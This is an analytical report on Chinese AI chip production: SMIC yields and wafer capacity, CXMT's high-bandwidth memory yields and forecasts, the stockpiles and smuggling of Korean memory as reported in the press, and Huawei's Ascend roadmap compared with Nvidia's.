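Smaller dies also address much of TechInsights' objection to N+3. In *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026), TechInsights said that combining them with advanced packaging would let Chinese companies reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

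### Published yields from 20% to 70%

The best-known yield figure comes from the Financial Times. In February 2025, its industry sources put the 910C's yield at nearly 40%, with a target of 60%, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. TrendForce noted that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had been 20% a year earlier. Morgan Stanley was more pessimistic about 2025 but expected rapid improvement, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

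The figures for SMIC's "5 nm" process have weaker sources. One comes from a press report in a SemiWiki forum post, *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*. Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent, claims tipster* attributes another to a social media tipster and reports that a second tipster called it made up.

| Chip or process | Yield | Date | Type of source |
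|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips | 20% | early 2024 | industry sources, through the Financial Times |
| Ascend 910C | nearly 40% | February 2025 | industry sources, through the Financial Times |
| Ascend 910B | 30% | 2025 | Morgan Stanley estimate |
| Ascend 910B | 70% | 2027 | Morgan Stanley forecast |
| SMIC 5 nm class | about 30% | 2025 | press report of an expected yield |
| SMIC 5 nm class | 60–70% | undated | disputed tip |

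Die size alone could explain much of the range of published yields. A 30% yield on the 910B's 665 mm² die implies about 0.18 defects per cm². If the tipster's 60–70% referred to a 137 mm² phone chip, the middle of that range would imply a higher defect density of 0.31 per cm², and the same process would yield only about 12% on the 910B's die.

"Yield" can also refer to different stages of production. Morgan Stanley's figure is for a chip with a single die, whereas a 910C needs two working dies and a successful packaging step. If Huawei packaged its dies without testing them, a 40% yield for the whole chip would require a yield of at least 63% for each die, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. If it tested them first, the meaning of the 40% would depend on the stage at which counting began. The Financial Times figure may also include dies made by TSMC, which TechInsights found in the 910Cs it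 opened.

An AI die contains many copies of the same computing core, so its maker can switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a slower version. A company that counts these dies as good will report a higher yield than the formula gives.

The people who supply the numbers have their own interests. Sources close to Huawei may want customers to believe that supply is improving, and the 40% figure came with the news that the Ascend line had become profitable. Banks publish yields to support a view on a company's shares, and that view can change quickly. Morgan Stanley cut its revenue forecasts for Chinese AI chips by more than half because of poor yields, then in October 2025 raised its 2027 forecast from 136 billion to 180 billion yuan, according to Investing.com's *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* (2025).

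The most credible yield range for N+2 in 2025 is 30% to 40% on a large die, although the bank may have seen the press reports before making its estimate. On a 400 mm² die, the same defect density would give a yield of about 48% to 58%. The Ascend 950 uses N+3, which is newer and needs more patterning steps, so its yield could well be lower. Epoch AI's example yield of 35% is therefore a reasonable cautious case.

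### Estimates of wafer capacity

Patel and colleagues give the highest estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, and call it conservative. Morgan Stanley's October 2025 estimate for that year is about half as large. Nikkei's figure is lower still, as reported in *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* (Tom's Hardware, February 2026).

| Estimate, in wafers a month | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
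|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at year end | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, 7 nm and below | 22,000 | 42,000 | not given |
| Nikkei, 7 nm and 5 nm | not given | below 20,000 in February | national target of 100,000 within one to two years |

UBS's figures for "advanced" Chinese factories are higher, at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers in 2025 and a target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027, but Tom's Hardware takes them to include processes as old as 28 nm. Morgan Stanley's numbers also vary. Its October forecast is 42,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, while Index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips* gives about the same number for 2028 but covers the broader category of 12 nm and below.

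Some of the disagreement may arise because SMIC can own machines before it can use them. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not have the supporting tools, so some of it might not form production lines in 2026. An analyst who infers capacity from equipment purchases could count such machines a year or more too soon.

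The estimates agree more closely that capacity is growing. Morgan Stanley estimates that it will nearly double in 2026, and TrendForce cited an August 2025 Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity the following year. TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reported that SMIC was using 93.7% of its total capacity by August 2026. That figure covers all of SMIC's factories, most of which make older types of chip, so it is weak evidence of how heavily the 7 nm lines are used.

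Only part of the 7 nm capacity goes to AI chips. Patel and colleagues explain that small phone processors made better business sense for SMIC while its yields on large dies were poor. Morgan Stanley estimated 7,000 AI wafers a month in 2025, rising to 18,000 at best by 2027. The 2025 number would be about a third of the bank's estimate of total capacity and about a sixth of SemiAnalysis's estimate.

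JP Morgan is more cautious and counts dies instead of wafers. It expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 dies of about 700 mm² in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At 78 dies per wafer and a 30% yield, the 2025 figure would take about 2,200 wafers a month, less than a third of Morgan Stanley's 7,000. JP Morgan also forecast a rise for Cambricon from 25,000–30,000 large dies in 2025 to 300,000–350,000 in 2026.

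Analysts also disagree about whether wafers are still the main constraint. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production by the end of that year, because memory would run short first. Ten months later, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. These assessments could both be right if Huawei gets wafers ahead of its smaller rivals, because many of them would then be short of wafers while Huawei was limited by memory.

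### Other Chinese factories at 7 nm

Huawei is also building its own factories. By Patel and colleagues' count, it has bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools, to equip the factories and to copy the tools. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that one plant for Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026. Once fully running, the three could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines were producing when the report was published.

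In February 2026, Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm chips, and reported that the Huawei-linked companies PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao were building pilot lines and development capacity. A forecast that adds three full factories to SMIC's output in 2026 is therefore probably too early.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has a firmer but much smaller plan. Its subsidiary Huali aims for a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*. Huali began the research in 2025 with help from Chinese toolmakers, including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier. The chip designer Biren is already using the line for a tape-out, the step in which a designer hands over a finished design for manufacturing.

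Huawei is working with Hua Hong on its 7nm process, according to The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing*. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. A licence could save Hua Hong years of development, but it would still have to lower the defect rate in its own factory. Even 3,000 wafers a month from Hua Hong would add only 5% to SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC in 2026.

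### From a month of wafers to working dies

Morgan Stanley's estimates for 2025 are detailed enough to follow one month of production through to finished chips:

1. SMIC starts 7,000 wafers for AI chips.
2. Each wafer has room for 78 dies of the 910B type, so the month's wafers hold 546,000.
3. At a yield of 30%, about 164,000 of them work.
4. A 910C needs two, so they are enough for about 82,000 chips.
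5. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips, Huawei gets about 66,000 910Cs.

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes six months to process a wafer and that packaging and assembly take another two, so wafers started in January become finished chips in September. New capacity that opens late in a year therefore adds nothing to that year's chip output. TSMC takes only 90 to 100 days to process a wafer on its comparable lines.

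Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal:

| Case | Wafers | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies | Chips before packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, Morgan Stanley 2025 | 7,000 | 78 | 30% | 164,000 | 82,000 |
| 950, same number of wafers | 7,000 | 143 | 35% | 350,000 | 175,000 |
| 910C, Morgan Stanley 2027 | 18,000 | 78 | 70% | 983,000 | 491,000 |

Morgan Stanley's assumptions imply that monthly output will grow sixfold between 2025 and 2027. Extra wafers account for a factor of about 2.6 and better yields for about 2.3, so yield matters almost as much as new factory space.

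By the same arithmetic, 20,000 wafers a month have room for only 1.56 million Ascend dies, of which 468,000 would work at a 30% yield. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is therefore wrong to put output from that many wafers at millions of dies per month. Tom's Hardware's figure of several million a year fits the calculation. Huawei could turn that many dies into chips only if it had enough memory.

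## Reported production and yields of Chinese high-bandwidth memory

In late 2026 the memory maker CXMT was preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, although only 20% to 30% of its output worked. Until then Huawei had built most of its AI chips with Korean memory that it had stockpiled before the December 2024 export controls or that was smuggled in afterward. The stockpile is now running out. The number of SMIC's logic dies that become finished chips over the next two years will depend largely on how quickly CXMT improves.

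### How a stack is made

HBM starts as DRAM dies on a wafer. The factory etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with metal to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry signals and power between the layers of the finished stack. The vias are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep, according to *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025). CXMT's HBM3E has about 3,000 of them in each layer, according to *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026).

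The factory then glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than a sheet of paper. It cuts the wafer into dies, stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die and bonds them together. The base die passes data between the stack and the processor. TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis* (2025) describes a Samsung HBM3E stack with twelve DRAM dies, in which each data line carries 9.8 billion bits a second. HBM3E has 1,024 data lines, so the stack moves about 1,250 gigabytes a second.

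Samsung and Micron bond the dies one at a time, with a film between them. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with an epoxy compound. This is faster and carries heat away better, but makes it harder to keep the thin dies from warping. CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*. Zakaria expected the change to slow CXMT down at first. The epoxy has to suit each company's process, and SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with the Japanese firm that supplies its epoxy.

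Losses multiply because each stage starts with only what survived the previous one. If 30% of the dies on a wafer work and the maker stacks eight without testing them, all eight will be good in only about one stack in 15,000 (0.30⁸). Makers therefore test the dies first. Stacking can still damage them, though, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 95.6% chance of surviving, about 70% of eight-layer stacks (0.956⁸) and 58% of twelve-layer stacks will work.

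### CXMT's yield of about 21%

HardverFokusz.hu splits CXMT's HBM3E yield into 30% at the wafer stage and 70% in stacking and packaging. Together they give:

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

(The article describes the 70% as an increase on the 30%, which can't be right, since later steps only lose dies. Multiplying gives almost exactly the overall yield of 20% that it reports.)

The result also fits a Reuters report of 28 October 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter put the yield at 20% to 30%. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) summarises that report and gives a yield of about 70% for SK Hynix. The gap may be larger, because TrendForce reported before Nvidia released the H200 that SK Hynix's yield was above the 60% to 70% the industry had assumed.

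At 21%, CXMT has to make about 38 DRAM dies for every working eight-layer stack. SK Hynix needs about 11.

If the split is right, most of the loss happens before stacking begins, and even perfect stacking would raise CXMT's yield to only 30%. Such a low yield is odd for a company that makes ordinary DRAM in huge quantities. The cause may be the TSVs, which TrendForce identified as a low-yield step in HBM3E generally, or dies that work but are too slow to meet the specification. Zakaria reported that CXMT was struggling with high-κ metal gates, a change of transistor materials that makes DRAM faster. Zakaria thought practice would solve the problem because China has most of the tools. CXMT has sent customers two versions of its HBM3E, a standard design and an update meant to improve yields.

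### The stockpile of Korean memory

Patel and colleagues counted about 13 million foreign HBM stacks that reached China before the controls took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million that it shipped between 2 December 2024, when Washington announced the controls, and 31 December, when companies had to comply.

Epoch AI estimates what was left for Huawei at the start of 2026:

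1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. One package in five failed, so Huawei used up 7.6 million.
4. That left 2.8 million stacks, enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses.

The remainder is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have had only 1.5 million left.

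Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile will last into 2026. Epoch AI assumes that some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, sparing about 150,000 chips' worth of the older stacks. The remaining stock is of limited use because most of it is HBM2E in 16-gigabyte stacks, and the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 chip that uses HBM, needs faster stacks of at least 24 gigabytes.

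### Estimates of smuggled memory

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled HBM. Epoch AI infers it from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold restricted memory to China. It treats any revenue above their normal level as payment for smuggled HBM and converts it at an assumed price:

smuggled gigabytes = (revenue − normal revenue) ÷ $15

An unexplained $150 million would thus count as 10 million gigabytes, or about 417,000 stacks of 24 gigabytes. Epoch AI assigns 80% of the total to Huawei and estimates that the 2026 supply is enough for about 80,000 950DTs, though it calls this estimate highly speculative.

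This method can overestimate smuggling, because a distributor's revenue can rise for legitimate reasons, especially when memory prices are soaring. It also misses smuggling through companies other than these two. Patel and colleagues thought this trade had stopped by September 2025, because revenue had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis exposed the trade.

The formula's price of $15 a gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack, may also be too low for recent sales. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen chip broker told The Information that an HBM3E unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. For a 24-gigabyte stack, that is about $167 a gigabyte. If the distributors' prices had risen as much as the broker's, the formula would overstate recent volumes about elevenfold.

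The Information also described how smugglers get foreign HBM into China. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether they restrict a package containing HBM depends on its processor. One smuggler runs a design firm that makes processors too weak to be useful in data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages are shipped to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

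Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. The story is good evidence of how the memory is smuggled but poor evidence of how much, because it relies on anonymous dealers and, as TechRadar pointed out, includes no shipment volumes or seizures. The tenfold rise in price suggests that smugglers can't meet the demand, although the worldwide memory shortage probably caused part of the increase.

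Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory, according to the same report. It has also told some of them that the Ascend 960DT, its next flagship, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. This suggests that Huawei does not expect Chinese HBM to be plentiful in 2027.

### HBM3 slips and HBM3E arrives

At the end of 2024 CXMT was still sampling HBM2, and TrendForce cited reports that low-volume production would begin by mid-2025. By October 2025 the company had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei, with large-scale production due in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. CXMT missed its target of the first half of 2026, Edaily reported in August. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that the project had slipped to the second half of 2026. In April, Korean media thought mass production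 was unlikely that year, according to Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026*.

CXMT began making the next generation, HBM3E, before it had produced HBM3 in volume. It started in August 2026 with small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. The industry calls this stage risk production, because the maker starts wafers before it has finished proving that the product works. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, are among the companies testing the memory with their processors, and could use it in commercial products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

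Reuters added in its October report that CXMT would start limited production within two months despite the low yield. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) attributes the decision to China's memory shortage and the restrictions on importing equipment. A company in an open market would normally wait, because customers could buy better memory for less, but Chinese AI chipmakers mostly can't. In September Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller rivals raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

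One of Reuters' sources said that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3. Zakaria had argued that the DRAM process CXMT was using in 2025 was good enough for HBM3 but not for anything more advanced. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, and by 2026 it and Samsung had moved on to HBM4, according to The Investor. CXMT is therefore about two years behind SK Hynix in starting HBM3E production, and further behind in speed and volume.

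Forecasters did better at predicting CXMT's first output than its mass production:

| Forecast | Source and date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 in low volume by mid-2025 | TrendForce, December 2024 | a small amount of HBM capacity by the end of 2025 |
| CXMT probably able to make HBM3E in 2026 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | trial production since August |
| about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | no volume production by late November |
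| HBM3 on a large scale in 2026 | DIGITIMES, October 2025 | missed so far |
| HBM3 yield no higher than 40% before the second half of 2026 | Zakaria, late 2025 | 20–30% for HBM3E in October |
| HBM3 mass production unlikely in 2026 | Tsai, April 2026 | correct so far |

Some of the error arose as outlets repeated earlier forecasts. Patel and colleagues wrote only that CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026. A South Korean newspaper cited SemiAnalysis for a possible start of mass production, which became a target in Chen's headline, *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production*. *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, in Tom's Hardware, gave a more cautious forecast. It allowed until 2027, which is still possible, for volume production of HBM3 and warned that problems with stacking, bonding and warping could hold it back.

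### Huawei's own-brand HBM

Huawei sells the 950DT with memory under its own brand, HiZQ 2.0, but has not said who makes the memory. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM from an unnamed supplier, and that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If both statements are right, Huawei is either shipping very little of this memory or getting at least some of it from abroad.

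The chip's specifications suggest that its memory could come from CXMT. Huawei lists versions with 96 and 144 gigabytes, both with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI concludes that the smaller version probably has four eight-layer stacks, where the larger has four twelve-layer ones. It rules out a 144-gigabyte chip with one failed stack, which would have 108 gigabytes and a bandwidth of only 3 terabytes a second. CXMT's HBM3E also has eight layers. Each stack in the chip runs at 1 terabyte a second, about 80% of the speed of Samsung's HBM3E, which would also fit CXMT's reported performance. But smuggled eight-layer stacks would fit the same positions, so only a teardown could show where the memory came from, as one did for the 910C.

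Huawei seems to be doing real design work on HBM. It plans to disclose a design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More pins would allow more bandwidth from each stack. Huawei and CXMT will both present memory research at ISSCC, a leading chip design conference, in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). But a conference paper is not evidence of yield, and Huawei would still need a factory that could make the design.

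### Slower memory in the Ascend 950PR

Huawei has also responded to the shortage with the 950PR, which has 128 gigabytes of slower memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. Epoch AI thinks this memory resembles LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT was also making plenty of LPDDR when the 950PR entered mass production in early 2026. However, CXMT may instead have designed a special type of DRAM for Huawei.

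Slow memory has little effect on how fast a chip processes a language model's prompt, but it greatly slows the generation of the answer. While processing the prompt, a stage called prefill, the chip can handle thousands of tokens together each time it fetches the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. While generating the answer, a stage called decode, the model produces one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for each one.

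A hypothetical model with 100 gigabytes of weights would fit on one chip. The 950PR would take 62.5 milliseconds to read all the weights, so it could produce at most 16 tokens a second for each user. The 950DT would take 25 milliseconds and could produce at most 40. Both chips have the same logic dies, so they would process a long prompt at about the same speed. A data centre can therefore use 950PRs to process prompts and save its scarce HBM for the chips that generate the answers.

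In 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for training leading models with reinforcement learning or running them on a large scale. Both involve a lot of decoding, so the objection holds for a data centre that has only 950PRs, but it is weaker where other chips do the decoding. Edaily notes that designers can also add bandwidth by using more LPDDR modules, which gives China more time, though it still considers HBM essential for the best training chips. Epoch AI finds no sign of similar memory in Huawei's plans through 2029, which suggests that the company regards the 950PR as a stopgap.

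### Ordinary DRAM is more profitable

CXMT makes HBM, LPDDR and the DDR memory used in computers and servers from the same limited supply of wafers. About 99% of its 2025 revenue came from DDR and LPDDR, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. CXMT has had good commercial reasons to keep concentrating on these products. Its average selling price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters up to March 2026, more than quadrupling overall, and its operating margin reached 70%. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM.

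HBM helped cause this. According to Digital Today, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron devote 18% to 28% of their DRAM capacity to HBM, and TrendForce considers the resulting shortage of ordinary memory the main reason for the price rise. Wang and colleagues expect the shortage to worsen in 2027. If CXMT also shifts capacity to HBM, there will be less ordinary memory. Zuhair, in *China’s Largest Memory Manufacturer, CXMT, Plans to Allocate a “Large Chunk*, made this point about consumer memory when CXMT reportedly planned to convert much of its production to HBM3. Solca (2026), in *China's CXMT makes important brakthrough to produce HBM3E memory chips*, likewise thought that HBM could take up CXMT's new capacity and keep DRAM prices high.

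At its current yield, CXMT would lose a lot of money by switching from ordinary DRAM to HBM at normal prices. It would have to make 38 dies for each eight-layer stack it sold, so a price of $360 would earn it about $9 per die. The smugglers' price of $4,000 would earn it about $105 per die. CXMT probably can't charge that much, but Reuters' sources expected its HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign products. Scarcity inside China may therefore make HBM worthwhile for CXMT even while ordinary DRAM is more profitable elsewhere.

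Wang and colleagues expect politics to matter more than prices. They assume the government will press CXMT to move wafers into HBM because it wants China to be self-sufficient in AI computing. Their forecast could therefore be too high if the government decides that phone and computer makers need the memory more.

### Capacity forecasts to 2030

Wang and colleagues forecast a twentyfold increase in the wafers CXMT starts for HBM within three years:

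| End of year | All CXMT wafers a month | Wafers a month for HBM | Share for HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Even in 2028, the share of CXMT's wafers used for HBM would be about the same as the lowest share among the three big makers today. CXMT clearly has the wafers, so the forecast depends on how many it can convert to HBM and how many working stacks they yield.

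Yield could matter as much as conversion. Raising CXMT's yield from 21% to SK Hynix's 70% would multiply output by 3.3, as would going from 30,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. If CXMT did both by the end of 2028, it would make eleven times as many stacks a month as it could from 30,000 wafers at today's yield.

The figure for the end of 2026 already looks doubtful. Wang and colleagues published it in June, before Reuters reported that CXMT was only about to begin limited production. In September, Epoch AI used it to estimate that CXMT and XMC would supply nearly a million working HBM stacks in 2026, enough for about 240,000 950DTs. That is hard to reconcile with Downing's report that nobody in China had HBM in volume by late November. Epoch AI also assumes that it takes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip, while TrendForce estimates that producing the HBM alone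 takes more than two quarters. Wafers that CXMT starts in December 2026 will probably not be in finished chips before the second half of 2027.

To convert a production line, CXMT needs extra machines for making TSVs, thinning wafers and stacking dies. Patel and colleagues said in 2025 that it did not yet have enough of these machines, although it had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. They thought that well-aimed export controls could greatly slow the conversion. According to Epoch AI, existing controls cover American TSV etching machines but not Japanese ones, and omit most bonding and cutting machines. Zakaria adds that two Chinese toolmakers, AMEC and Naura, already sell TSV etching machines that appear good enough. CXMT can also send its wafers to packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu, which are building their own stacking lines. A shortage of equipment is therefore more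 likely to delay CXMT than to stop it.

The forecasts become much rougher after 2028. Epoch AI cites analysts who expect CXMT to triple its total DRAM capacity by 2030, and extends the trend in the table to put more than 30% of that capacity into HBM. CXMT would then make roughly 300,000 HBM wafers a month, about ten times as many as at the end of 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected only 490,000 wafers a month in 2030 for all of CXMT's products. Nine months later Wang and colleagues, also writing for SemiAnalysis, expected CXMT to pass that level by the end of 2028.

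XMC, JHICC and Swaysure should also have significant HBM capacity by 2030, but there is little evidence about how much. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT through 2028. Some estimates put total Chinese DRAM production at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's optimistic case is 2 million, with 30%, or 600,000, used for HBM. This HBM figure is 18 times its figure for the end of 2026.

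These wafers may still produce memory that is a generation or more behind. Zakaria expects CXMT to be able to shrink its DRAM for about two more generations without EUV machines, as Micron did, which would let it reach HBM4. The base die is harder to make because the best HBM4 uses logic made at 5 nm or below, where SMIC's yields are poor. CXMT could instead use a 12 nm base die, or one made with its own DRAM process, but performance would be lower. For the next generation, HBM4E, both the DRAM and the base die would be difficult for China. Samsung and SK Hynix sent HBM4E samples to customers in the spring of 2026.

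## Huawei's published roadmap compared with Nvidia's

Supplies of logic dies and memory limit how many AI chips Huawei can make, but the value of each chip depends partly on its design. Huawei and Nvidia both publish plans for new designs years ahead, with launch dates, arithmetic speeds and memory sizes. These roadmaps are weak evidence of how many chips the companies will ship but better evidence of how good the chips will be, because customers plan data centres around the announced specifications and soon notice if a chip falls short.

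### The chips side by side

In September 2025 Huawei announced the Ascend 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT for the end of that year, the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028 (Fortune, 2025). PR stands for prefill and recommendation, and DT for decode and training; the DT versions have much faster memory. A year later Huawei split the 960 into two versions and brought both forward. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

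The table gives arithmetic speed in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second) for 8-bit (FP8) and 4-bit (FP4) numbers. The specifications from the 960 onwards come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the rest come from Epoch AI.

| Date | Huawei chip | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth | Nvidia chip | FP4 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
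| early 2026 | 950PR | 1 | 2 | 1.6 TB/s | B300 | 13.5 | 8 TB/s |
| late 2026 | 950DT | 1 | 2 | 4 TB/s | Rubin | about 35 | 22 TB/s |
| early 2027 | 960DT | 2 | 4 | 9.6 TB/s | Rubin | about 35 | 22 TB/s |
| third quarter 2027 | 960PR | 2 | 8 | 2.4 TB/s | Rubin | about 35 | 22 TB/s |
| 2028 | 970 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 TB/s | Rubin Ultra | about 38 | about 31 TB/s |
| 2029 | 980 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 TB/s | Feynman | not given | not given |
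| 2030 | 990 | not given | not given | not given | Feynman or its successor | not given | not given |

The Rubin Ultra figures are Epoch AI's median estimates. Its estimates range from one to two times Rubin's speed, or 9 to 18 times the speed of a 4-petaflop Ascend 960. These ratios imply a speed of about 35 petaflops for Rubin.

At FP4 the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950, but the gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs about $40,000 and a 950DT about $20,000. At those prices, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. However, Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the $20,000 doesn't include that increase, Nvidia offers 5.4 times as much speed and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

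### What the earlier 960 changes

Before Huawei moved up the 960's release, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead in arithmetic speed to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. That is the ratio between a Rubin and a 950 (35 ÷ 2), which would have been the relevant comparison for most of 2027 under Huawei's old schedule. It is also the ratio between a Rubin Ultra, at the top of its estimated range, and a 960 (70 ÷ 4), but the densest Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly been delayed to 2028.

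With the new dates, the 2027 comparison is between Rubin and the 960. The earlier date narrows the FP4 gap to about 9 times when the 960DT comes out and about 4 times with the 960PR.

The 960PR's improvement is narrow, though. Shilov (2026) noted in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that its FP4 speed is double what Huawei had led people to expect. Its FP8 speed is still the same as the 960DT's, so the gain helps only with work that tolerates 4-bit numbers. Its memory is also slower than the 950DT's.

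Epoch AI put Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia at the chip level. It reasoned that the 950 has half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and that the 970 would be the first Ascend to come close to the B200 of late 2024. Under the revised roadmap, the lag depends on which specification one compares:

| Specification | Huawei chip | Comparable Nvidia chip | Lag |
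|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed | 960DT, early 2027 | H100, 2022 | more than 4 years |
| FP4 speed | 960PR, third quarter 2027 | B200, late 2024 | just under 3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 960DT, early 2027 | B200, late 2024 | just over 2 years |

No single Ascend chip approaches the B200 in both FP4 speed and bandwidth until the 970 in 2028. Three to four years is still a fair estimate of the lag for a chip that has to do every kind of work. The lag could be somewhat shorter for a data centre that divides the work between PR and DT chips.

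Launching the 960DT early also adds little total computing power while memory is scarce. Each chip uses 288 gigabytes to deliver 2 petaflops at FP8, the same amount of memory per petaflop as the 144-gigabyte 950DT. The 96-gigabyte 950DT provides 50% more computing power per gigabyte.

The 960DT's specifications would fit eight twelve-layer stacks of 36 gigabytes, each running at 1.2 terabytes a second. That is close to Samsung's HBM3E and faster than the stacks in the 950DT, which is consistent with the report that Huawei has told customers to expect mostly Korean memory in this chip. The 980 would be much harder to supply because, if it used eight stacks, each would need to run at 4.8 terabytes a second, nearly four times as fast as Samsung's HBM3E.

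### Larger dies and larger packages

Huawei cannot rely on SMIC for much smaller transistors. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950, and the 970 to move to N+4, which is only about 20% denser. But Huawei's target for the 970 is 3.6 times the FP8 speed of the 950. Allowing for the density gain, the remaining factor of about three would have to come from more silicon or a better design.

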